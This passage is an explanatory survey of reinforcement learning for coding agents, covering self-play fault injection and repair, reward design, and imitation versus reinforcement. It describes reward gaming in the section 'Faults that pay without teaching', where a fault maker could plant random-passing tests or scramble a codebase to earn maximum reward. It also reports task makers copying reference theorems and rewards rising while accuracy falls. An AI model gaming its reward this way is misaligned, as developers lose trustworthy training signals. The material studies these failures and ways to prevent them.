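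If the software works, the developer can check how many groups contain only passes and how many contain only failures. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a guide based on failed runs with small numbers of GPUs, recommends this check when the reward is stuck at zero. It also recommends checking that the scoring program reads answers correctly. If the model earns some reward but its solve rate doesn't change, the tasks may be too hard for it.

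Learning also stops, less obviously, when the model becomes so sure of its choices that its eight attempts are nearly the same, because they will then all pass or all fail. Developers watch for this by measuring entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible tokens and low when it nearly always picks the same one. In one of Verma's runs, the entropy of a search agent collapsed at step 30.

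An average over all tokens can hide differences between a model's reasoning and its final answers. During the Beam run, the typical probability of a token in the final answers rose from 78% to 94%, while that of a token in the reasoning fell slightly, from 53% to 50%. Comparing pass@1 with pass@k is a more direct way to check whether training is narrowing the range of tasks the model can solve. If pass@1 rises while pass@10 falls, the model is solving some tasks more reliably but losing the ability to solve others. Both measures rose in Golubev and colleagues' run, and Cursor reports that both rose for Composer 2.

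Longer attempts are a bad sign only if results don't improve. In Du and colleagues' run, attempts more than doubled in length while the score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 64.0% to 70.4%. Some of the extra length came from more careful work. The model looked at 6.9 files before its first edit, up from 3.5, and reread a file after changing it in 98.1% of attempts, up from 73.6%. It became only slightly better at recovering from failed commands. Attempts can also get shorter as a model improves. In Mehta and colleagues' run, the median length of an attempt at DeepSWE fell from 150 steps to 98.

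When attempts get longer but results don't improve, the agent is often stuck in a loop. Many developers discard attempts that run out of context, because it is hard to tell from them whether the agent was close to a solution. Golubev and colleagues found that this can make looping more common. Many of the discarded attempts are loops, so the model is never penalised for them. Mehta and colleagues discarded such attempts without reporting this problem, while Cursor saw no benefit in discarding them and kept them.

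Scores can rise and then fall because of a mismatch between the software that generates attempts and the software that trains on them. Halfway through their run, Golubev and colleagues installed an update that filtered out the model's least likely tokens during generation. Scores improved at first, then got worse after five to ten rounds, because the training calculation still treated every token as possible. Performance recovered when they turned the filter off. Beam's developers filtered out unlikely tokens on purpose, but they recorded which tokens remained at each step and used the same set in training.

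A model can get worse during training while its reward keeps rising, which makes the failure easy to miss. In one of Verma's runs, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while the model's accuracy fell. A developer can catch this by regularly testing the model on tasks outside the training set and by reading some of the highest-reward attempts.

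## Letting the model break the programs it repairs

In self-play, the model creates its own tasks, so they can become harder as it improves. BugLab did something similar in 2021 with small edits to single functions. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, by Wei and colleagues, introduced Self-play SWE-RL, which extended the idea to whole repositories. The paper came out in December 2025 and appeared at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

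One model plays two roles under different instructions. The fault maker breaks a working program, and the solver repairs programs broken in this way. Both roles use the same parameters, so training the model in one role also changes how it behaves in the other.

### Five files that define a fault

The fault maker starts with a container image that holds a program and its dependencies. SWE-smith needs a test command and a log parser for each program, but here the model has to find the tests and work out how to run them. It then submits five files:

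| File | Purpose | In the parcel program |
|---|---|---|
| `bug_inject.diff` | Breaks the code | Deletes the surcharge for heavy parcels |
| `test_script.sh` | Runs the chosen tests | Runs both parcel tests |
| `test_files.txt` | Lists the test files to restore before scoring | Names the file with the two tests |
| `test_parser.py` | Turns the test output into a list of passes and failures | Reports one pass and one failure |
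| `test_weaken.diff` | Removes or loosens tests that reveal the fault | Deletes the heavy-parcel test |

For each fault, the model receives randomly chosen instructions either to delete substantial pieces of code or to undo past changes that it finds in the version history. In both cases, it must then fix anything that stops the program from running at all.

Before the solver sees a fault, a series of automatic checks confirms that:

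- the listed test files exist in the original program and include every file that the fault maker weakened;
- the script and parser work on the original program and report enough passing tests;
- the fault changes enough files and makes enough of those tests fail;
- weakening the tests hides at least some of the failures;
- every changed file contributes to the fault.

The first check requires the program to already have tests, though nobody has to explain them to the model. For the last check, the system restores one changed file at a time and requires at least one failing test to pass again. This removes irrelevant edits, but it also rejects some faults that would make good exercises. Suppose a fault breaks both the `--insure` option and the premium calculation, which are in separate files, and the only failing test uses both. The test still fails when either file is restored alone, so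 the system discards the fault. SWE-Hub's developers found that planted faults lacked this kind of repair, which requires coordinated changes to several files.

### What the solver sees

The system applies the fault, weakens the tests and replaces the version history with a single new commit, so the solver cannot look up the original code. The solver gets no written description of the problem. It gets the weakening file in reverse, with a fixed message asking it to make the code pass these improved tests:

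```diff
+def test_heavy_parcel():
+    assert shipping_cost(12, False) == 9
```

Before scoring, the system restores the original test files, so the solver gains nothing by editing them. A repair earns +1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise.

Wei and colleagues had also tried having the model write issue descriptions. Their 32-billion-parameter model often copied the tests into the description, contradicted itself, or kept producing the same text. Using tests as the task statement avoids this problem, but the solver can then see everything that determines its reward. The flat surcharge of 4 euros would therefore earn the full reward. The researchers did not observe such overfitting, but they suggest keeping some tests private in future versions.

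### Faults made from failed repairs

Suppose the solver tries to restore the surcharge by writing `cost = cost + 2 * weight`. A 12-kilogram parcel now costs 29 euros, so the test still fails. The system can use the resulting program as a new task, called a second-order fault.

When code is missing, the solver mostly has to rebuild it. A second-order fault gives it practice at correcting code that is present but contains a mistake a programmer might make. The researchers stop at the second order because further rounds would be more likely to repeat existing faults.

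### How hard a fault should be

The fault maker's reward depends on s, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

- −1 if the fault fails a check
- −α if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails
- 1 − (1 + α)s otherwise

Wei and colleagues set α to 0.8 and typically gave the solver eight attempts at each fault. The fault maker earns 0.775 if one attempt succeeds, 0.55 if two do, and −0.575 if seven do. The solver therefore earns more when faults are easy, while the fault maker earns more when they are hard, provided the solver repairs them at least once.

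The fault maker earns its highest reward when the solver succeeds in just one of eight attempts, but aiming for that is risky. If the solver's true chance of success is one in eight, all eight attempts will fail 34% of the time, and the fault maker then gets a reward of −0.8. The best target is therefore a somewhat easier fault.

Let p be the true solve rate and G the number of attempts. The formula 1 − (1 + α)s also gives the correct reward when every attempt succeeds, since it equals −α at s = 1. It is wrong only when every attempt fails. It would then give 1 instead of −α, which is too high by 1 + α, and this happens with probability (1 − p)^G. Since the average value of s is p, the expected reward is

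1 − (1 + α)p − (1 + α)(1 − p)^G

This is highest where its derivative is zero, which requires G(1 − p)^(G−1) = 1. The best true solve rate is therefore

p = 1 − G^(−1/(G−1))

For eight attempts, the optimal solve rate is 25.7%. The paper's appendix gives around 20%, based on a plot of the expected reward. The difference hardly matters, because the expected reward is 0.37 at 25.7% and 0.34 at 20%. The optimum depends on the number of attempts but not on α. It is 37% with four attempts and 17% with sixteen, because a larger group is less likely to miss a rare success.

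At 25.7%, about nine groups in ten contain both successes and failures, so the fault maker's ideal task is also one that GRPO can usually learn from.

### Self-made tasks against human-made ones

The researchers started from a version of Code World Model, Meta's open coding model, that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. Self-play raised its score by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 on SWE-bench Pro. The run used about 2.5 billion tokens over 150 steps on 512 GPUs, 448 of which generated attempts.

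For comparison, the group trained the same model by reinforcement learning in the same environments, but with human-written issues and their tests and commands. The self-play model scored higher throughout training. Wei and colleagues estimate the noise on SWE-bench Verified at about two points, so the gains over the starting model are clearly real. The lead over the model trained on human-written issues is less certain, because successive scores from one run are not independent.

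Both runs used reinforcement learning, so the comparison gives some evidence about the effect of the task source. But self-play also trains the model to make faults, and its solver works from tests instead of written issues. Any of these differences could have helped. Still, the model improved at resolving written issues without practising on any during self-play.

### Which parts of self-play helped

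The group also removed or changed parts of the method and measured the results on all 1,231 tasks from the two benchmarks.

Training the model only to make faults lowered its score. Training it only to repair a fixed set of faults from earlier self-play runs did worse than full self-play. The researchers conclude that the model needs a changing supply of tasks and also learns from making them, since making them requires it to find working tests and understand the code. The experiment does not separate these two explanations.

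The instructions for creating bugs also affected how well the solver learned. When simply asked for bugs, the model ended up making trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1, and training on these produced the weakest solver. Telling the model to delete code produced a stronger solver, and telling it to mix deletions with reversals of past changes produced the strongest.

Feedback from the solver, by contrast, made almost no difference. A fault maker that earned +1 for any valid fault and −1 for any invalid one did nearly as well as one rewarded according to the solve rate. Wei and colleagues suspect that the solve rate is too noisy to learn from, and the reward formula supports this. A fault of ideal difficulty earns 0.37 on average, and one with a 50% solve rate earns 0.09. But the reward for a single ideal fault has a standard deviation of 0.44, so it is hard to tell the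 two apart from one group of eight attempts.

The feedback can also disappear. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) describes a theorem-proving solver whose attempts became so alike that nearly every problem had a solve rate of 0 or 1, which left the model that proposed the problems with nothing to learn from.

If the solve rate matters so little, the validity checks may account for most of the improvement. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Survive or Collapse* on a simpler exercise in which one role writes a short Python program and the other, the solver, predicts its output. With a filter that admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice, accuracy rose from about 14% to between 67% and 71% under all three combinations of rewards tested. Two of these rewarded the solver only for agreeing with its own other attempts. Without the filter, accuracy fell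 below 1% under all four combinations tested, including two that checked every answer against the program's real output.

### Faults that pay without teaching

Wei and colleagues point out that a clever enough fault maker could earn the maximum reward while teaching the solver nothing. It could add a test that passes at random about a quarter of the time, whatever the solver does. Requiring repeatable results would not prevent this, because the test could calculate a pseudo-random number from the text of the solver's code.

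Self-play SWE-RL restores the original test files, but the fault maker could still put a random failure in the program itself and then scramble the whole codebase so that nobody could find it. A less extreme strategy is to make one narrow kind of task harder and harder. In arithmetic, for instance, a task maker could keep adding digits to multiplication problems, so that the solver always faced a suitable level of difficulty but never practised anything else.

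Chess does not have this problem, because a player can only win by playing chess well. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend keeping self-play shallow and basing it on many real repositories. They did not see their own model adopt these strategies, but longer training became unstable and the model began to write gibberish. They also tried self-play on just 23 repositories from the two benchmarks, using versions older than any test task. This worked no better than training on more repositories unrelated to the benchmarks.

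### Reruns with other models

Two other groups have run Self-play SWE-RL as a baseline for their own methods. Xiao, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Socratic-SWE*, used a 9-billion-parameter model and 12,000 generated tasks per round. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 42.6% to 47.0% in three rounds, but only to 48.0% after two more. They attribute the levelling off partly to the fixed set of repositories, which yields fewer new kinds of task over time. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) cites an analysis that similarly links lasting improvement in self-play to how much information the generated tasks supply rather than how many there are.

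In *SWE-growth*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller gain. Starting from 101 resolved issues, Self-play SWE-RL raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Pro from 27.7% to 29.1%, which is within the noise. The result is weak evidence of what the method can do at full scale, because the experiment was far smaller than the original. Their comparable runs with a teacher model generated about 100 million tokens each.

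The study by Liang and colleagues is more useful for showing where self-play wastes effort. In a trial with 63 generated tasks and four attempts at each, the solver failed every attempt on 47 tasks, passed every attempt on three, and had mixed results on 13. A stronger teacher model solved 17 of the 47 at least once. Liang and colleagues therefore have the solver imitate the teacher on tasks that only the teacher can solve reliably, and then use reinforcement learning on tasks where the solver sometimes succeeds but the teacher does better. The fault maker earns a reward when its task is useful for either kind of training.

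This raised the score to 31.7%. Adding teacher demonstrations to ordinary self-play, without choosing tasks this way, gave 29.9%. The method is less independent than ordinary self-play because it needs another model that can already solve some of the tasks.

### Drift towards unrealistic faults

A failing test shows that a program is broken, but not that anyone would break it that way. Consider this change to the parcel function:

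```python
    if weight > 10 and weight % 7 != 5:
        cost = cost + 2 * (weight - 10)
```

The surcharge now disappears for parcels of 12, 19 or 26 kilograms. The fault is valid because the heavy-parcel test fails and the light-parcel test passes, but a programmer is unlikely to write it. Rewarding a fault maker only for validity and difficulty does not discourage such code.

*Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (Choi, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. The model could make any edits to correct Python functions, and then tried to repair the results. It received a reward of 1 for a valid fault if one, two or three of four repair attempts succeeded, and −0.2 if all or none did. The expected reward is highest when the true solve rate is 50%, so it favours easier faults than Self-play SWE-RL does.

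To find out whether the practice carried over to other faults, the group built BugSourceBench. It has 127 test tasks, each with four broken versions of the same function:

- In the human version, annotators made one to four small changes to a correct solution.
- In the human-edited version, they altered a wrong solution by GPT-5 mini while keeping it wrong.
- The other two versions are failed solutions by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and the stronger gpt-oss-20b.

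Because the tasks and tests are the same, any difference in the repair rate comes from the faults. In one task, a function should add up each row of a table and plot the proportion of the variation that a statistical method explains. Both models added up the columns instead. The human-edited version added up the rows correctly but plotted the amount of variation instead of the proportion.

During ordinary self-play, the fault maker produced harder faults, as intended, and the solver got better at repairing them. But on BugSourceBench, the solver improved at first and later got worse, most of all on faults that people had written or edited. Using separate models for the two roles did not prevent this.

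The human faults are also somewhat artificial, because the annotators planted them on instructions to make realistic mistakes.

### Anchoring self-play to a reference set

Choi and colleagues counter the drift with a collection of 900 reference faults, drawn equally from the four sources but from different tasks than the test. The solver sometimes repairs a reference fault instead of a generated one. The fault maker gets a small bonus when its edit resembles the reference faults more than its recent edits did. To measure resemblance, a separate model turns each edit into a list of numbers, and the system compares these with the numbers for the five most similar reference edits.

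The table gives the percentage of faults that each model repaired in one attempt. The bottom three rows use different reference sets.

| Training | Average | Human | Human-edited | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 58.3 | 30.8 | 7.1 | 7.0 |
| Ordinary self-play | 29.1 | 63.7 | 31.5 | 8.7 | 12.6 |
| Anchored to human faults | 32.0 | 67.5 | 37.8 | 11.8 | 11.0 |
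| Anchored to model faults | 34.4 | 65.4 | 41.7 | 13.4 | 17.3 |
| Anchored to all four sources | 36.1 | 65.0 | 37.0 | 21.3 | 21.3 |

(The paper prints the averages for the human and model reference sets the wrong way round, so the table follows the individual scores. The paper's text and an appendix table also give much lower figures for human faults.)

Anchoring to all four sources raised the average from 29.1% to 36.1%, but about three quarters of that gain came from the two sets of model-written faults. On human faults, which suffered most from drift, anchoring beat ordinary self-play by only 1.3 points, or fewer than two of the 127 tasks. Each of these scores has a standard error of about 4.3 points, so the difference is indistinguishable from noise.

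Neither technique had much effect on its own. Adding only the reference faults to the solver's practice brought the average to 29.5%, and adding only the similarity bonus brought it to 30.9%. Choi and colleagues suggest that the bonus keeps the generated faults realistic, while the reference faults keep the solver in practice as the generated ones change.

Some of the improvement probably comes from the reference set and the test containing the same four kinds of fault. The anchored model's lead over ordinary self-play is much smaller on DebugBench, an outside collection of 1,340 broken Python programs. It repaired 60.3% of them, compared with 58.7% after ordinary self-play and 55.0% before training. When the group trained on DebugBench's own tasks instead, the anchored model repaired 66.3% of the held-out ones, compared with 58.7% after ordinary self-play.

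### Single functions and whole repositories

Wei and colleagues saw no comparable decline. Their solver kept improving on real issues for all 150 steps, without any reference faults. But the two experiments differ in many ways. Choi and colleagues' model rewrites one whole function at a time, so it never has to search a project or run commands. Their fault maker could also make any change, while Wei and colleagues told theirs to delete code or reverse real changes.

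The closest match in Self-play SWE-RL is the version in which the model was simply told to create bugs. It also did worst, although its faults became trivial instead of strange. Restricting the fault maker is not enough. When Choi and colleagues limited theirs to a menu of rule-based edits, the trained model repaired 23.4% of faults on average, less than before training. Reversed changes may work better because they bring back code that people once wrote.

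Xiao and colleagues found signs of drift in whole repositories too. When they rewarded the task maker for tasks on which the solver had mixed results, it often produced tasks about obscure details of a library, which the solver sometimes got right by luck. They therefore tried a reward based on what a task would teach. The reward is higher the more closely training on the task shifts the model's parameters in the same direction as training on a set of trusted tasks. With this reward, the task maker produced more common mistakes, such as loops that stop one step too early and arguments in the wrong order.

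| Reward for the task maker | Solver's score on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| Higher for harder tasks | 47.4% |
| Highest at a 50% solve rate, falling off evenly | 48.2% |
| Highest for the most mixed results | 48.8% |
| Agreement with 100 trusted tasks | 50.4% |
| Agreement and medium difficulty combined | 50.6% |

Each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the order is only suggestive. The new reward can't explain the whole lead over Self-play SWE-RL, which scored 47.0% in the same study, because Xiao and colleagues' task maker also receives notes on the solver's past mistakes. Without those notes, their method scored 46.2%.

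*CompassPlay* (2026) tests the same kind of reward more cleanly, on short Python exercises and with three runs per method. Its reference set was 32 mathematics problems. Rewarding agreement with these problems instead of difficulty raised the average coding score from 56.9% to 58.4%, a gain of about three and a half times its standard error. The mathematics gain was larger, at 2.7 points, but is less certain because it varied so much between runs.

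A task maker can also learn to copy the reference set. In a theorem-proving experiment, *CompassPlay* showed the task maker the theorem it used as the reference. After 75 rounds, 96% of the proposed theorems that qualified for a reward were near copies, many with only the names changed. Reducing the reward for tasks that shared too much text with the original suppressed the copying. Choi and colleagues' fault maker never sees the reference faults, so it cannot copy them, but it could still learn to repeat the few kinds of edit that score well.

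## Practice compared with imitation

Many developers use a gym for imitation, as with SWE-smith and RepoFactory, and also for practice, so they have to decide how much of each to use. A model trained by imitation can go wrong in situations its examples didn't cover, while practice can only build on what the model already does some of the time.

### Small mistakes in long attempts

Le and colleagues objected that when a model trained by imitation makes an early mistake, it ends up in situations it never saw in training, where it makes more mistakes. They were writing about single programs, and an agent that takes a hundred steps has many more chances to end up in such situations.

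In 2010 Ross and Bagnell worked out how much damage this can do. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, restate the bound, which up to a constant factor is

loss ≤ R × H × ε

The loss is the average difference in reward between teacher and student. H is the number of steps, R is the most reward an attempt can earn, and ε is the chance that the student acts differently from the teacher at a typical step of one of the teacher's attempts. If every step can earn one point, R equals H, and the loss can reach H²ε.

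In an attempt of 100 steps with ε at 0.1%, the worst case is that one mistake spoils every step from then on. A mistake at the first step then loses 100 points, one at the second step loses 99, and so on. The expected loss is about 0.001 × (100 + 99 + … + 1) = 0.001 × 5,050, or 5 points, which is within the bound of 10. With 200 steps it is about 20 points, four times as much, because a longer attempt has more chances for a first mistake and more steps for that mistake to spoil. If the student could recover from each mistake at once, its expected loss over 100 steps would be only 0.1 points.

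A coding gym usually gives a single reward of 0 or 1 at the end, so R is 1 and the bound grows only in proportion to the number of steps, though it can still be large. If ε is 0.1% per step, the student departs from the teacher at least once in 9.5% of 100-step attempts. If ε is 1%, it does so in 63% of them.

Foster and colleagues reply that the usual analysis is too pessimistic about how well a student can learn from a given number of rollouts. They study the logarithmic loss, the standard one for language models, which penalises the student by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each of the teacher's actions. Added up over a rollout, these penalties equal the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole rollout. Training therefore limits the chance that the student departs from the teacher anywhere in an attempt, and the loss is at most about

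R × log|Π| / n

where n is the number of rollouts and |Π| is the number of different policies that the student could learn. The number of steps has dropped out. With a single reward at the end, the same number of rollouts gives the same guarantee for 100 steps as for 1,000. With a point for every step, the loss grows in proportion to the number of steps instead of its square.

The result holds only if the student can represent the teacher's policy exactly, which a small model imitating a much larger one probably can't. The student must also use the same parameters at every step, as language models do. Finally, the teacher must always act the same way in the same situation, whereas a language model normally draws its actions at random. If the teacher acts randomly, quadratic growth can return when every step earns reward, unless mistakes are easy to recover from.

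In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the student's loss did not grow with the length of the attempt, so length alone doesn't rule out imitation. But students still get stuck in practice, as SWE-smith's did when it kept repeating the same kind of command.

Reinforcement learning avoids the problem because the model trains on the situations it gets itself into. In a compromise called DAgger, the student acts and the teacher supplies the action it would have taken at each point. Cursor's textual hints work similarly, except that the teacher is the model with the hint.

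### The limits of the teacher

These guarantees are relative to the teacher, so even a student that imitates perfectly only matches the teacher's performance. Students usually fall short of that in practice, as RepoFactory's did. Discarding the teacher's failed rollouts can raise the limit a little, but successful rollouts contain mistakes too. Tao and colleagues warn that a student trained equally on every step may learn the teacher's errors along with its repairs.

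Imitating a stronger model can still work better than reinforcement learning without one. A 72-billion-parameter model trained by imitation alone on *OpenSWE*, the collection that Fu and colleagues built, solved 66.0% of SWE-bench Verified. Golubev and colleagues also started from a Qwen2.5 model of that size and reached 39.0% with reinforcement learning and no teacher. The comparison is uneven because *OpenSWE* had far more environments and came later, but it shows how much performance a developer may give up by not using a stronger model's rollouts.

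Training on more rollouts brings diminishing gains. *R2E-Gym* trained students on between 100 and 3,200 rollouts. A 14-billion-parameter student began to level off at about 800, while a 32-billion-parameter student was still improving at 3,200. Learning the teacher's written reasoning also helped. The larger student solved 34.4% of SWE-bench Verified when it learned both the reasoning and the actions, and 30.4% when it learned only the actions.

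*ExecCritic* (2026) shows that reinforcement learning can improve an agent further once the gains from imitation shrink. Its agent writes tests that should fail on a faulty program and pass on the corrected one. It succeeded on about 22% of SWE-bench Verified issues with no teacher rollouts, 27% with 1,000, 35% with 3,000 and 39% with 5,000. Increasing the number to 10,000 brought diminishing returns, but reinforcement learning from the 5,000-rollout version raised the figure to 62.2%. A likely reason is that fixed rollouts only give the student examples to copy, whereas the reward distinguishes valid from invalid tests among those the student writes itself.

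### How much one attempt can teach

Practice cannot reinforce a solution that the model never produces. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on tasks from SWE-smith and SWE-Gym brought little improvement, and that the model often failed every attempt at a task. R2E-Gym's tasks worked better because the model could already solve enough of them. (This DeepSWE is a coding agent, unrelated to the later benchmark of the same name.)

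Even a mixture of passes and failures carries little information. For a task with solve rate q, the result of one attempt is worth on average

−q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

bits. This is 1 bit at a solve rate of 50%, 0.72 at 20%, 0.29 at 5% and 0.08 at 1%. Eight attempts at a task with a 20% solve rate therefore supply at most 5.8 bits, however many thousands of tokens they contain.

A student that imitates a teacher's rollout learns from every token. If the rollout has 10,000 tokens and the student would have given each of them a probability of 80%, each token provides log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32 bits, and the whole rollout provides about 3,200 bits. Most of those bits are about the teacher's wording and habits, while the few bits from a reward are about whether the program works. The student can therefore learn a lot quickly by imitation, and can learn from reward, more slowly, which parts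 matter.

Mehta and colleagues took advantage of how little information each attempt provides by training only a small add-on and leaving their model's trillion parameters unchanged, since other researchers had found that this works as well as full training for reinforcement learning. Their partial credit also carries more information than a pass-or-fail reward. With 12 checks, the reward has 13 possible values and can supply up to 3.7 bits.

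A reward based on tests also misses anything the tests don't check. While training Composer 2, Cursor saw the model start to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments, or to use none of its tools except the terminal. Neither habit necessarily makes a test fail, so Cursor added separate rewards for coding style and communication. When a model learns by imitation, well-written examples show it good style without a separate reward.

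### SWE-RL and its imitating twin

*SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) made one of the closest comparisons between the methods on real repairs. The researchers gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct the text of a GitHub issue and the relevant files, and asked it to reason and then propose an edit. The reward was −1 for an edit in the wrong format, and otherwise ranged from 0 to 1 depending on how closely the edit's text matched the human edit. They ran no tests, so they could use old changes from projects that nobody had managed to set up, but correct repairs scored lower if their text differed from the human edit.

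The imitation baseline was the same starting model, trained on examples made from the same collection of old changes. The original Llama model wrote the reasoning in these examples, so the baseline did not learn from a stronger teacher. The two runs differed in the rest of their data, since the baseline also trained on general coding and conversation examples, and in the amount of practice, since the reinforcement run generated 819,200 attempts.

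On SWE-bench Verified, with the files to be repaired supplied and one edit allowed, the untrained model solved 5.4% of tasks, the imitator 29.6% and the reinforced model 34.8%. The 5.2-point lead is about 1.8 times its standard error, so it is suggestive. Much of both gains came from learning the format. Only 12.2% of the untrained model's edits had the correct one, compared with about 96% after either kind of training. (The paper's headline score of 41.0% is not comparable, because it comes from choosing among 500 proposed repairs for each issue.)

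Wei and colleagues then tested skills that the repair training was not meant to improve. They report that imitation made the model worse at these skills on average and reinforcement learning made it better.

| Skill | Untrained | Imitation | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing functions | 76.2 | 73.2 | 79.9 |
| Using libraries (average of two tests) | 28.8 | 25.0 | 28.8 |
| Predicting what code does (average of two tests) | 61.2 | 71.8 | 73.6 |
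| Mathematics, required answer format | 63.2 | 54.0 | 73.7 |
| Mathematics, other answer format also accepted | 70.9 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| General knowledge | 86.5 | 85.3 | 86.8 |

Whether imitation helps or hurts depends on how the mathematics answers are scored. When scoring accepts only one answer format, imitation lowers the average over the five skills from 63.2 to 61.8. When it also accepts a second common format, imitation raises the average from 64.7 to 65.4. The model trained with reinforcement learning averages 68.5 either way, so it still leads imitation by about three points under the looser scoring, but most of its apparent advantage in mathematics came from following the answer format.

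Training with a reward given only for an exact match with the human edit led to a final score of 29.0% instead of 34.8%. The average reward was still close to zero at the end of training because the model so rarely produced an exact match.

### R2E-Gym against DeepSWE

Two 32-billion-parameter agents trained on nearly the same tasks seem to offer a simpler comparison. *R2E-Gym* trained its agent to imitate 3,321 successful rollouts by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the agent solved 34.4% of SWE-bench Verified. Together AI and its partners trained DeepSWE-Preview with reinforcement learning on about 4,500 R2E-Gym tasks, and it solved 42.2%.

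However, the two agents started from different models. The agent trained by imitation started from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which solved 7.0%, and the agent trained by reinforcement learning started from the newer Qwen3-32B, which solved 23%. Imitation therefore added 27 points and reinforcement learning added 19. These gains are not a fair comparison of the methods, because a weaker model has more easy improvements to make.

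In a less prominent but more informative experiment from the same project, Together AI trained the same starting model, Qwen3-32B, to imitate rollouts by Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4. The resulting models did slightly worse than SWE-smith's student, which solved 40.2%, so reinforcement learning beat imitation by a few points at most. Reinforcement learning was also expensive, using 64 GPUs for six days, or about $28,000 at the $3 per GPU-hour assumed earlier.

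### Does imitation only memorise?

The title of *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu et al., 2025) sums up the case against imitation, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT). According to the summary in *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), the study trained an 11-billion-parameter model on an arithmetic card game and a navigation task, then tested it with changed rules and unfamiliar images. Imitation worked well on familiar cases but poorly on changed ones, while reinforcement learning carried over to both the new rules and the new images. In the parcel exercise, a model trained by imitation might still charge extra only above 10 kilograms after the task statement had lowered the limit to 5. The study also found that the model needed some imitation first so that it would follow instructions and answer in a stable format.

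Critics object to how such studies carried out imitation. Lin (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, attributes much of the failure to training on one fixed wording of the instructions, which the model learns along with the task. When training combined varied instructions with worked reasoning, imitation matched or beat reinforcement, including on puzzles harder than those in training. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) adds that earlier comparisons often left out long worked reasoning, used examples of uneven quality, or started from small or early models.

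The amount of data was also unequal. Reinforcement learning typically trains on eight attempts at each problem, while imitation trains on one solution, as Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning, such as science and planning. Reinforcement raised the average score on these tests from 33.8 to 43.8. Imitation did worse when given one correct solution per problem, but when given about 39,000 correct solutions, as many as the model had found during reinforcement, it nearly caught up. When 98,000 incorrect attempts were added to match the total number of attempts in reinforcement, imitation did as well as reinforcement or better. The incorrect attempts may have helped because many of their steps were right.

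Larger sets also contained more of the unusual ways to solve a problem, and the model used these more often on the new kinds of reasoning. This fits the critics' view that variety matters more than the training method.

The best result came from a mixture with 90% of its rollouts from a model that had already been through reinforcement learning and 10% from a stronger model, so imitation still relied on another model's practice. The scores partly reflect answer format, as in SWE-RL. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, one imitator scored 1.1%, far below random guessing, while the reinforced model scored 45.7%. The imitator probably gave many answers in a form that the scoring program could not read. That test accounts for 3.7 points of the difference between their twelve-test averages.

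Mehta and colleagues provide good evidence that the effects of reinforcement learning on coding agents carry over beyond the training tasks. Their model improved on all six outside benchmarks they tried, including two with harnesses it had never used in training. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, its score rose from 67.4% to 82.0%. But they did not train a model by imitation on the same tasks, so their results don't show whether imitation would have carried over less well. They work for Surge AI, which supplied the tasks.

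### New abilities or greater reliability?

Suppose a model solves problem A in 30% of its attempts and problem B in 2%. After reinforcement learning, it solves A in 90% of its attempts and never solves B. Its average solve rate has risen from 16% to 45%. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the old model would almost certainly solve both, while the new one would solve only A.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. Models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. With 128 attempts at each problem in one mathematics set, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9 percentage points more before reinforcement learning than after it.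 Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this, since for 24 of the 25 hardest problems that the original model solved in one set, at least one of its solutions had valid reasoning.

The original models also assigned fairly high probability to the reinforced models' reasoning. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement makes existing abilities more reliable but adds no new ones, and sometimes removes rare ones. Imitating a stronger teacher did let models solve problems they could not solve before.

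Cursor disputes that this applies to Composer 2. During its reinforcement learning, both the average score and the best-of-K score, which corresponds to pass@k, rose on held-out tasks. Cursor takes this as a sign that the model learned to reach more correct solutions rather than only favouring those it already knew. Other coding agents show the same pattern. Golubev and colleagues' model improved its scores for both one attempt and ten. In Mohsin and colleagues' work, the share of held-out issues solved within eight attempts rose from 51.1% after imitation to 60.7% after reinforcement learning.

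These results contradict the earlier ones less directly than they seem to. The original models in Yue and colleagues' study often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to catch up, so a rise with eight or ten attempts is compatible with their finding. Their programming tests also used short programs written in one response, and they suggested that repeated interaction with an environment might give a different result.

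Practice might give a model new abilities by making its individual decisions more reliable. Suppose a repair takes 20 decisions, and the model gets each one right 70% of the time. It then succeeds in 0.08% of attempts, and even 64 attempts give it only a 5% chance of at least one success. If training raises each decision to 95%, it succeeds in 36% of attempts. The model could already make each decision correctly before training, but it almost never completed the repair. Whether the improvement counts as a new ability is partly a matter of definition, but it does for someone who wants the repair.

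Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested this with an agent that answers questions by searching a small collection of texts. They trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement and another by imitation, on the same 200 questions. On 100 new questions where the second search depended on the result of the first, the untrained model solved 77 within 64 attempts, the reinforcement-trained model 81 and the imitation-trained model 73. With a single attempt, the reinforcement-trained model did slightly worse than the untrained one, at 33.5% against 36.3%. This pattern is the reverse of what Yue and colleagues found.

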